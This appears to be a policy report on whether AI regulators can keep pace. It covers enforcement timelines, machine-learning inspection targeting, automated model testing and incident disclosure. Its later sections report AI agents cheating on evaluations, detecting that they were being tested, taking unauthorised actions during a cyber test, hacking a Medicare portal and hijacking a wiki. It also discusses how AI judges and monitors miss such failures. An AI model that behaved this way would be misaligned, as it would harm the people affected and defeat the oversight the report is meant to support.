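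Let p be the share of a process that AI speeds up, and s how many times faster that share becomes. If the process used to take 1 unit of time, the unaffected part still takes 1 − p and the faster part takes p/s. The process as a whole therefore speeds up by:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 40% of the work in a process (p = 0.4) and does it five times as fast (s = 5), the process takes 0.6 + 0.08 = 0.68 of the original time, making it 1.47 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the other 0.6 would remain, so the process could be at most 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as fast.

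An enforcement case has many steps that AI can't speed up. A regulator must usually tell the company what it is accused of, give it time to reply, perhaps hold a hearing, and defend the decision if the company appeals. The example below uses invented numbers and assumes that AI makes the reading and drafting five times faster.

| Stage | Weeks before | Weeks after | Staff hours before | Staff hours after |
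|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering and reading evidence | 25 | 5 | 900 | 180 |
| Drafting the charges and decision | 15 | 3 | 500 | 100 |
| Company's time to reply | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Hearing and senior review | 10 | 10 | 300 | 300 |
| Appeal | 40 | 40 | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 100 | 68 | 2,000 | 880 |

The case goes from 100 weeks to 68, the same speed-up of 1.47. But staff hours fall by more than half, because officials can work on something else while a company writes its reply. The same team could therefore handle 2.27 times as many cases, even though each would still take more than a year. The coverage ratio depends more on staff hours than on the length of each case, though the length matters more to anyone harmed by an AI system in the meantime.

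If the team sends 2.27 times as many cases to the same few hearing officers and judges, the cases will wait there instead. To get the full benefit of faster investigators, the agency would need more hearing officers and the courts would need more judges.

Real cases can be far slower. In November 2010, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, opened a formal case about how Google displayed its shopping service in search results. It fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017, and Google lost its final appeal in September 2024. The appeals took just over seven of the almost 14 years. Even if AI had cut the investigation to one day, the whole case would have gone only about 1.9 times as fast.

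The length of an appeal matters less if the company has to obey in the meantime. In the EU, an appeal does not normally suspend the Commission's decision, and Google had 90 days to change its conduct. In the invented case, the regulator reaches its decision in 28 weeks instead of 60, or 2.14 times as fast. A legislature that wants faster AI enforcement could therefore gain a lot by letting urgent orders take effect before an appeal ends, perhaps more than by buying better software.

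American law has moved in the other direction for some cases. As Caputo explains, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *SEC v. Jarkesy* requires agencies to take certain civil-penalty cases to federal court, before a jury, instead of deciding them in-house. If going to court added 40 weeks to the invented case, the same AI tools would shorten it from 140 weeks to 108, making it only 1.30 times as fast.

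AI could speed up a larger share of the work at AISI and CAISI than at the AI Office, provided that companies supply their models promptly. More of their work is technical, and they hold no hearings when they test a model and impose no penalties that a company could appeal. The AI Office has stronger legal powers than AISI, but using them requires a slower process.

### Rules, old systems and purchasing

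The formula suggests that governments should look for savings in the slow steps as well as in better tools. Jennifer Pahlka, a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States, has made this case for years. In *Recoding America* (2023), she argues that public services often fail because officials must follow layers of rules that no one has removed, and that new technology then automates those rules.

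Pahlka's best-known example is California's unemployment office, which built up an enormous backlog of claims during the pandemic. The state hired thousands of people to help. But the rules were so complicated that only staff with many years of experience could handle the difficult claims, and those staff now had to train the newcomers. One official who had worked there for 17 years still called himself the new guy. Faster computers would have helped little unless someone also simplified the rules.

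Caputo traces many of the layers to the courts, which mostly check whether an agency followed the proper steps and gave reasons, so agencies learn to protect themselves with more documentation. The law asks for a "concise general statement" of the basis for a new rule, but the three-year revision of the air-quality standard came with 200 pages of explanation. Companies that want to delay a rule can search such documents for mistakes.

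Governments have placed similar layers of rules on their own use of AI. In September 2025, GAO counted 94 current AI requirements in federal laws, orders and guidance that applied to or affected the whole government. Some of these are meant to speed up agencies' adoption of AI, but the guidance keeps changing. The White House budget office issued rules for agencies' use of AI in March 2024 and replaced them in April 2025, so agencies that had written plans under the old rules had to review them.

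Old computer systems limit how much an AI assistant can help, because it can only use the records it can reach. Australian agencies had difficulty connecting Copilot to programs that Microsoft didn't make, and when officials asked it to search for documents, it often found outdated ones. A regulator with 20 years of case files in three incompatible databases would have to make the databases compatible before an AI agent could do much with the files.

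Government purchasing is slow partly because suppliers have to comply with so many policies. Companies that wanted to sell technology to Pennsylvania had to comply with 93 policies, totaling more than 500 pages. Officials in the ChatGPT pilot used the chatbot to help merge these into 34. This is a promising use of AI because it reduces the slow part of the process (1 − p) rather than speeding up a part that was already quick. Merging the policies also required officials with the authority to change them.

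There are competing explanations. In the Brazilian study, the explanation given is a lack of training. In the British business department, staff who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves to use Copilot were significantly more satisfied with it, although satisfaction doesn't measure output and keen users probably practise more. Pahlka and Caputo rely on cases and history, and neither has measured how much of the delay comes from procedure and how much from too few staff. For a small AI regulator, the shortage of staff may well be the bigger problem.

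### What the slow steps protect

Defenders of procedure reply that many of these steps exist for good reasons. A company's right to see and answer the charges lets a regulator find out when it has misread the evidence. Published reasons let people outside the agency object, including those who think it has been too lenient. An open record is also one of the few ways for others to notice when companies have too much influence over their regulator.

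When a government automates accusations and weakens the safeguards around them, it can make wrong accusations faster. Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt spread people's yearly income evenly over the year, compared it with their benefit claims, and sent out demands for repayment. It used simple arithmetic rather than modern AI. Many recipients had irregular earnings and owed nothing, but they had to prove it. The scheme was unlawful, and the government later repaid or cancelled more than A$1.7 billion of debts.

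AI companies have good lawyers and are in much less danger than someone on benefits, but those lawyers will also find any step a regulator skips. In the invented case, dropping the ten weeks for the company's reply would cut the process from 68 weeks to 58. If a court then annulled the decision and the regulator had to start again, the case would take 116 weeks. Dropping the step saves time on average only if it raises the risk of annulment by less than about 17 percentage points. That calculation doesn't include the harm of punishing a company that did nothing wrong.

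American courts use a test from the 1976 case *Mathews v. Eldridge* to decide how much procedure is enough. They consider how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how far another safeguard would reduce that risk, and how much the safeguard would burden the government. AI could justify less procedure in some respects and more in others. It makes some safeguards less burdensome, since a company can search a large case file in hours and may need less time to reply. It also introduces new mistakes, such as the imaginary court cases in Pennsylvania, which may call for an extra check.

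Some steps protect hardly anyone, and the two sides disagree mainly about which ones. Few people would argue that 93 purchasing policies protect anyone's rights. Hearings have a stronger claim to do so, and Caputo doesn't want to abolish them or judicial review. Under one of Caputo's proposals, "deference to audit", courts would check whether an agency had properly tested and monitored the AI tools it relied on. One test of a tool could then serve for hundreds of cases, so the work of review would grow more slowly than the number of decisions. No court has adopted the idea. It would also require each agency to employ people who can test an AI tool well enough to convince a judge, and AI regulators already struggle to hire such people.

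## Using AI to inspect companies and test AI models

An agency that can't hire enough inspectors can use machine learning to better choose where to send the ones it has. Regulators were doing this well before chatbots became popular, and researchers have measured some of the results.

The process has five stages. The agency collects data on the companies it oversees, and software flags those most likely to be breaking the rules. An inspector or investigator looks into the flagged cases, and an official decides what to do about them. The agency then uses the outcomes to improve the software.

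### How much better targeting finds

Under the US Clean Water Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and state governments regulate more than 300,000 facilities but can inspect fewer than 10% of them in a year, according to Stanford News (2018). Three Stanford researchers trained a model on past inspections to predict which facilities would fail an inspection, using facts such as location and industry. They estimated from simulations that inspecting the riskiest facilities could detect more than seven times as many violations. That estimate fell to twice as many when they gave every facility some chance of inspection and accounted for differences between states' inspection budgets.

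*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied workplace inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Each year OSHA listed workplaces with high injury rates. If a local office couldn't visit every workplace on its list, software randomly chose which ones it should inspect. This let the researchers compare similar workplaces with and without a planned inspection, using 16,141 cases from the lists for 2001 to 2010. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

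That benefit came from inspections that OSHA had chosen without machine learning. The researchers then used machine learning to estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit was likely to prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

OSHA's lists were weaker partly because they relied on old records. The 2008 list, for example, used injuries from 2006, and a workplace with many injuries in one year may have been unlucky. Johnson and colleagues note that their own data came from employers, who might underreport injuries after an inspection to avoid another one. The researchers therefore focused on injuries that kept people off work, which employers tend to report more accurately.

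The best evidence that targeting works in practice comes from hazardous waste inspections. Researchers working with the EPA trained a model to predict where inspectors would find severe violations. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* reports a simulated gain of 46%. But the data covered only about 2% of sites, and the EPA had not chosen them at random, so the model might have done badly at other sites. According to the E&E Lab, the University of Chicago group behind the project, regulators remained unconvinced.

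The researchers therefore ran a national field test, described by the economist Katherine Meckel, in which the EPA and the model each chose half of the facilities to inspect. Inspectors found severe violations 79% more often at the facilities the model chose than at those the EPA chose. In preliminary figures from the University of Chicago (2019), the two rates were 40% and 22%. Over roughly 1,190 inspections, using the model would find 214 more violators than the EPA's method, or the same number with 535 fewer inspections.

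| Inspections | Gain | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Water pollution | 7 times as many violations found, or 2 times with practical limits | Simulated |
| Workplace safety, OSHA's own lists | 9% fewer serious injuries after an inspection | Realised, without machine learning |
| Workplace safety, better lists | Up to 2 times as many injuries prevented | Simulated |
| Hazardous waste, past data | 46% higher detection rate | Simulated |
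| Hazardous waste, field test | 79% higher detection rate | Realised |

Better targeting doesn't change the coverage ratio if a task means one inspection. But if a task means finding one serious violator, targeting raised *a* by almost 80% in the field test. That is roughly what the hypothetical regulator needed to keep up on a flat budget, and far more than AI office assistants have achieved in trials.

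The EPA decided to use the model nationwide, but a list of risky sites helps only if inspectors visit them. E&E News' *Watchdog* reports that the EPA and the states inspected 5,499 of 6,827 large hazardous-waste producers between 2020 and 2024, leaving about a fifth uninspected. They found at least one violation at 85% of the sites they visited. Because violations are so common, the model is useful mainly for finding the severe ones.

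Newer deployments have produced little evidence of this quality. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it was using Elsa, a language-model tool, to identify high-priority inspection targets and help review scientific documents. The announcement gave no detection rates. England's Environment Agency is moving from fixed-interval to risk-based inspections, according to Envirotec's *Environment Agency to deploy AI to target waste crime and non-compliance* (2026). It plans to search companies' waste returns for anomalies and use economic data to spot sites that might become hazards if their owners went bankrupt. These tools may work well, but regulators need a comparison like the EPA's to find out.

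### Where each stage can fail

Data collection misses companies that hide their activities. The operator of an illegal waste dump files no waste returns, so software that searches returns for anomalies won't find the dump. Honest companies with thorough records can also look worse than careless ones that record little.

Flagging companies for investigation produces many false alarms when serious violations are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 companies are seriously breaking the rules, and a tool flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It flags 585 companies, of which only 90, or about 15%, are serious offenders. An agency that can investigate 200 companies would find about 31 serious offenders if it chose at random from the flagged companies, compared with about 2 if it chose at random from all 10,000. But about 169 of its investigations would find no serious offence, and it would not investigate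 the other 385 flagged companies.

*The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance* examines models for enforcing the Clean Water Act and shows that design choices can create or reduce unequal treatment of different communities. For example, someone has to decide how large a violation must be before the software counts it, and that decision determines which neighbourhoods get inspectors.

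Investigators may ignore a good list or trust a bad one. The EPA's researchers propose a trial to study this. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* (2026) describes a plan to give air-pollution inspectors access to a model's predictions in stages and measure whether the inspectors change their plans and find more violations. The researchers estimate that the model could almost double detection, but this estimate also comes from a simulation.

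At the decision stage, an agency has to justify its actions to the company and perhaps to a court. In *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends that agencies consider whether officials can understand and explain a tool's output, and whether the tool is taking over decisions that belong to people. ACUS also recommends that agencies train staff to assess the output before relying on it. If a tool provided a meaningful basis for an inspection or a prosecution, the agency should tell the company so when it gives notice of the action. Companies should also have a way to complain.

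This is advice rather than law, and it drew partly on a presidential order that Donald Trump revoked in January 2025 and on budget-office rules that the White House has since replaced. But an agency still has to give reasons for its decisions. A software flag is a poor reason for a fine but a much better reason for an inspection, after which the agency can rely on what the inspector saw. Two of the Securities and Exchange Commission's tools fit this pattern because they support investigations by people. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a draft report for ACUS, describes one that identifies suspicious company filings and another that looks for insider trading by comparing traders who profited with traders who lost money.

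ACUS wants agencies to publish which tools they use and where the data come from, but too much detail would help companies avoid detection. ACUS's *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) accepts that agencies may withhold some information for this reason. An agency can reasonably say that it analyses waste returns without saying which numbers trigger a visit.

Software that learns from inspection results gets no new information about unflagged sites if inspectors never visit them. A new kind of violation could then spread at sites it rates as safe. Inspectors can address this by choosing some sites at random. In the invented example, reserving 20 of the 200 investigations for random selection would mean finding about three fewer offenders, which seems worthwhile for discovering what the software misses. Random selection also means that a company with a low risk score can't be sure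 it won't be inspected.

### Automating tests of AI models

Public bodies that test AI models face a similar shortage of expert attention. In a modern test, the testers give a model a task, such as breaking into a practice computer network, as well as software tools and a closed environment to work in. The model may take hundreds of steps. The testers need to know whether and how it succeeded, which they learn from the transcript, a record of everything the model wrote and did.

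AISI has automated much of the work of testing AI models. In May 2024 it released Inspect, free software that runs tests, scores the results and keeps records. A companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made tests. AISI reports that other governments use Inspect, and that Apollo Research, a private group that tests models, gave up its own system after trying Inspect for three months. A new institute can therefore start with tools that took AISI two years to build, although it still needs secure computers and people who know which tests matter.

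Reading the transcripts used to be the slow part of testing AI agents. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a systematic analysis of 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long. If they averaged 30 pages and a person needed two minutes a page, reading them all once would take about 6,400 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work.

CAISI had the same problem when it looked for cheating, in which a model gets the right result in a way the test's designers didn't intend. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), it gave each transcript to three AI reviewers, along with the intended solution, a list of known ways to cheat, and examples of what counts as cheating. Each reviewer flagged suspicious messages, explained why, and gave a confidence score from 1 to 10. CAISI reported the cases with an average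 score of at least 5.

AISI uses similar "scanners" to find transcripts in which a model refused a task, lacked a tool it needed, or appeared to detect that it was being tested. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends that people read some transcripts before designing a scanner and then check a sample of its results. Such tools have been useful. In July 2026, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its tests of cyber capabilities. Without a way to detect cheating, testers could easily credit a model with skills it doesn't have.

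Automation has helped AISI do a wide range of testing with only a little over 100 technical staff. It published cyber evaluations of models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI, and tested the safeguards that companies use to monitor their own AI systems. It is unclear how many people this would have taken without automation, but reading the transcripts alone would have required several.

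### The computing power and access this needs

Automated tests save labour but use a lot of computing power. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) shows that a model's score depends heavily on how many tokens the testers let it use. Models needed a budget of at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the tasks in AISI's main set of cyber tests. With 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model could reliably complete tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes. With 50 million, it could complete tasks that take four hours.

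A tester that can't afford enough computing will underestimate what a model can do, and this error is growing because newer models benefit more from extra computing. The computing a task needs also rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would take to do it. As models become able to do longer tasks, testing them properly will cost more unless tokens get cheaper at the same rate.

Simple tests are cheap. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one academic project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 test runs, or less than $2 each. Long tests can cost much more. Suppose a million tokens cost $5 (an invented price) and a tester runs 100 tasks ten times each. Running this one set of tests on one model would cost $12,500 at 2.5 million tokens per run and $250,000 at 50 million. The larger amount is 2.5% of CAISI's $10 million.

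Testers can save money by spending less on questions they have already answered. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* describes a method that repeats a test only until the estimate is precise enough, whereas ordinary tests repeat every item the same number of times. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that AISI released software based on this method partly because companies now release models so quickly that there is less time to test them.

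AISI still gets access to models only when companies agree to it, and money can't replace that access. Companies sometimes let AISI switch off the filters that block dangerous requests so it can measure what the model itself can do. An outside tester using the public version might learn only that the filters work.

This kind of access also makes testing riskier. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test in July in which AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations over the internet. AISI discovered the problem afterwards through its general security monitoring, because it had not built anything to monitor the test as it ran. It has found no resulting harm, but is adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. A small team that automates its tests also needs to set aside resources to supervise them.

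### What automated tests miss

A test can only find the kind of problem it is designed to detect. Karanicolas gives an example from American courts, some of which used software called COMPAS to predict whether defendants would commit another crime. The company that made it checked its accuracy, which was about the same for Black and white defendants. But the software tended to overestimate the risk for Black defendants and underestimate it for white defendants. The company's audits missed this because they measured only how often the software was wrong.

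Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. In an AISI experiment in April 2026, an AI agent inside a closed test environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff, despite precautions. A scanner can find transcripts in which a model mentions the test, but a model that noticed the test and didn't mention it would be much harder to catch. Making tests more realistic helps, but it takes skilled work and has to be repeated as models improve.

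AI judges make mistakes. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report on tests by public bodies from nine jurisdictions, including Britain, Japan and the European Commission. The testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, involving fraud and leaks of private information. Two other models and human reviewers judged whether each response was safe. One AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%.

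The AI judges were usually more lenient than people. In one task, an agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In another, a judge noted that the agent had begun a harmful task but still recorded its response as an outright refusal. AISI first described the exercise in July 2025, so today's judges are probably better. People also disagreed about borderline cases, so some of the gap reflects unclear questions rather than bad judges.

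A tester can correct for an AI judge's average leniency by having people grade a random sample of runs. This works less well for rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs and people check 200 runs, there is an 82% chance that their sample contains no example.

Adding more AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Three judges that each miss 20% of dangerous responses will all miss the same one 0.8% of the time if their errors are independent, but up to 20% of the time if they share the same blind spots. *Hodoscope*, an article about a tool for examining what AI agents do, warns that agents and the AI systems that monitor them have had similar training. It recommends using software to organise the evidence and leaving the final judgement to a person. This is safer, but it takes expert time that automation was meant to save.

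### When checking is cheaper than producing

Overseers can use AI too, so some people expect oversight to keep up with AI. This works only if checking something takes much less money and computing power than producing it, because companies have far more of both.

Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 safety documents a year. An AI system reads them all, and 20% then need five hours each of an expert's time, for a total of 1,000 hours. If companies use AI to produce ten times as many documents, the regulator will need 10,000 expert hours unless it can cut the share that goes to an expert from 20% to 2%. It could hardly do that safely with AI judges that are wrong 15% of the time.

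Mathematics is the most favourable case for automated checking. In a language such as Lean, whoever writes a proof states every step so precisely that a computer can check it against fixed rules. Finding the proof may take years of work, but checking it usually takes a tiny fraction of that effort. Nobody has to trust whoever wrote it, or even know whether it was a person or an AI system. People only need to check that the statement proved is the one they care about.

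Parts of AI oversight come close to this. For example, a regulator can check an attack that an AI tool has found by running it. Software can also add up the figures in a company's report, or compare the digital fingerprints of the model the company submitted for testing and the model it released. These checks are cheap and hard to cheat if the regulator has access to the files.

Most regulatory questions don't have answers that software can check. A regulator may have to decide whether a company took reasonable precautions, whether a hiring tool's unequal results are justified, or whether a remaining risk is acceptable. Reasonable experts disagree about these questions. AI may also improve more slowly at answering them than at tasks with checkable answers. AISI found that extra computing helped models most on tasks where they could check their own work, such as writing code, and added little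 on a set of health questions.

Even for technical questions, confirming that a model is dangerous is much easier than confirming that it is safe. One successful attack proves that a safeguard has a flaw, but the next attack could still succeed after a thousand have failed. AI tools therefore help most when a regulator has to prove a fault, as in an enforcement case. They help less under a system like the MONITOR Act's, which would require officials to be satisfied that a model is safe before approving it.

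Governments can make more questions checkable by changing what they require of companies. A law could require companies to keep tamper-evident logs of what their AI systems do, or to pass tests with standards fixed in advance. Companies might then design their models to pass those particular tests. To prevent that, a regulator would need to keep some tests secret and replace them often, which requires the same scarce experts.

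## How AI adds to what regulators must watch

AI helps regulators with their work but also adds to it. Companies improve their models faster, anyone can send officials a long letter with almost no effort, and software finds faults faster than people can fix them. All of this raises W, the number of tasks that arise in a year. But W includes only the tasks a regulator knows about, and companies know of problems that governments don't.

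### Faster models and more agents

The best evidence on the pace of AI development comes from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

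METR relied partly on an index that combines models' scores on many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI but is quite unsure of that share. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause.

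In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

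Both statements could be true. "Recursive self-improvement" can simply mean that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and that help might keep progress on its old trend while new improvements become harder to find. Or the October report may have used measures that missed the change. Both statements come from Google, so a regulator planning its staffing would have to guess.

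The effect on workload depends on what the regulator examines. A regulator that retests a company's models after every gain that used to take six months would run two rounds of tests a year at the old pace, 2.8 if progress were 1.4 times as fast, and 3.8 if it were 1.9 times as fast. The increase could be much larger if the regulator instead had to inspect changes to the company's software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. METR found that models are nearing the maximum score on many of Anthropic's tests, so testers have to write harder tests as well as run tests more often.

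AI agents add to regulators' workload by causing incidents. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The company reviewed billions of evaluation and training runs to look for past incidents. A regulator could hardly do the same by hand. Reading just one in every million of two billion runs, at an hour each, would take 2,000 hours, or more than a year of one person's time. If 20 of the two billion runs included a serious incident, the chance of finding any of them in that sample would be about 1 in 50,000. Regulators therefore depend on the companies to search their own records and report what they find.

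### Text that costs almost nothing to write

Public bodies have long relied on the effort of writing to keep the number of letters and comments they receive manageable, but this was already failing before chatbots. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general found in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had sent 7.7 million of them with automated software.

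Copies and near-copies are easy to group together, but AI can word every comment differently. Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, tested this in 2019 with GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards. Weiss submitted 1,001 AI-written comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, more than half of the comments the government received. In a follow-up survey, people could not tell them from genuine ones (*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions*).

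Some of the best measurements concern complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which handles Americans' disputes with banks and credit agencies. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI had helped write about 18% of the text of these complaints by late 2024. Complaints nearly doubled, from about 1.7 million in 2023 to about 3.2 million in 2024.

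AI does not explain the whole increase. Even if 18% of the 2024 complaints existed only because of AI, that would be about 580,000, less than two-fifths of the rise. Most of the growth was in complaints about credit reports, which were already increasing quickly before ChatGPT appeared. Some of the extra complaints are also useful. Shin, Kim and Shin (2023) found that AI-assisted complaints to the CFPB were more likely to win the consumer some relief. If AI helps people describe real harms clearly, the regulator has more work but also learns about more of the problems it is meant to address.

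Requests for information could be a heavier burden, because each needs its own search. Under British freedom of information law, a public body outside central government can refuse a request on cost grounds only if finding the information would take more than about 18 hours. Someone could use a chatbot to write 20 different requests in a few minutes and, in principle, create up to 360 hours of work. Public bodies may refuse vexatious requests and combine similar ones, which limits the extra work. Few publish how many requests AI helped to write, so the size of the problem is unclear.

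### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

The clearest evidence that AI can find problems faster than people deal with them comes from computer security. More than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

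Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has barely changed. For 100,000 flaws, that comes to 1,400, about twice as many as the year before, and defenders don't know in advance which flaws attackers will exploit.

Fixes have not kept pace with the discovery of flaws everywhere. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% were therefore marked as fixed, although some reports were surely recent and some fixes may not have been added to the list. Large companies can fix more flaws, and Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October alone, according to Krebs on Security (2026), but much of the world's software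 depends on volunteers who can't fix as many.

The surge also creates work for government. NIST, the American standards agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database, where analysts add details such as severity to the reports. In March 2025 NIST announced that it was processing reports about as fast as it had before a slowdown the previous year. But submissions had risen by 32% in 2024, so its backlog was growing even before the much larger surge of 2026. If NIST had been exactly keeping up before the slowdown, the same output would have given it a coverage ratio of 1/1.32, or 0.76.

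Regulators could find weaknesses in AI models faster than people can deal with them. A testing body with better tools may find ten times as many, but someone still has to decide which ones matter, tell the company, and check the repair. Publishing the unrepaired ones would put pressure on the company but also help attackers.

### What companies know and governments don't

Every regulator faces some information asymmetry, meaning that the companies it oversees know things it doesn't. The problem is severe in AI because the companies hold the models, the records of what those models did, and most of the evidence on how fast the models are improving. A regulator could finish every task on its list, with a coverage ratio of 1, and still miss a serious incident that no one had reported to it.

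METR's assessment is a good example because Anthropic was unusually open. METR saw internal data on training, computing and unreleased models' scores, and interviewed about 15 staff, though it did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow further acceleration. The public, including most governments, can therefore read METR's conclusion but can't check much of the reasoning.

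Anthropic explained that the information could speed up other AI developers. That is a decent reason not to publish it, since faster competitors would also create more work for overseers, but a weaker reason to keep it from a government body that can protect secrets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the full evidence.

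The assessment was also limited because it was voluntary. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A government body that can test models only with companies' agreement has the same reason to avoid criticising them.

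Even an accurate public statement can leave out what an overseer most needs to know. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". A reader could easily have taken this to mean a factor of 1.3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators.

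The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Faster reading tools would not have helped officials reach this conclusion, because the document they could read did not contain the numbers they needed.

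### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

Incidents can stay hidden even when the victim is a government. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

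OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal system without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent hacked into the portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September, the company emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.

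Nobody read that email for almost 36 hours. Services Australia's security team found it in a daily check of the inbox, spent a weekend and two working days confirming that the weakness was real, and began repairs. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security bodies and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

| Period in 2026 | Days | State of knowledge |
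|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 | OpenAI had not recorded the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 | OpenAI knew, but the government did not |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | Services Australia had the email, but the prime minister's office did not know |
| Total | 92 | |

A more productive Australian government could have shortened only the last nine days, about a tenth of the total. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The harm appears to have been limited. Albanese said in September that the government did not believe anyone's personal information had been accessed (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). But three other government systems may have been compromised (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM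 calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*), and a more harmful breach could have stayed hidden for just as long.

Another disclosure also came late. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI did not confirm that a group of its agents had hijacked a German wiki until after Reuters broke the story. Some employees had known about the hijacking for weeks.

### Reporting duties and evaluators inside the company

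A legal duty to report incidents quickly would have shortened the 29-day delay. Companies can follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, they are expected to submit an initial report within five days when a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. If that rule had covered the Medicare case, the prime minister's office would have known after about 68 days instead of 92.

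The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". But its definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the theft of a file of health statistics may well not count. A broader definition would give regulators more early warnings but also more trivial reports. The Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and will have to decide how broad its definition should be.

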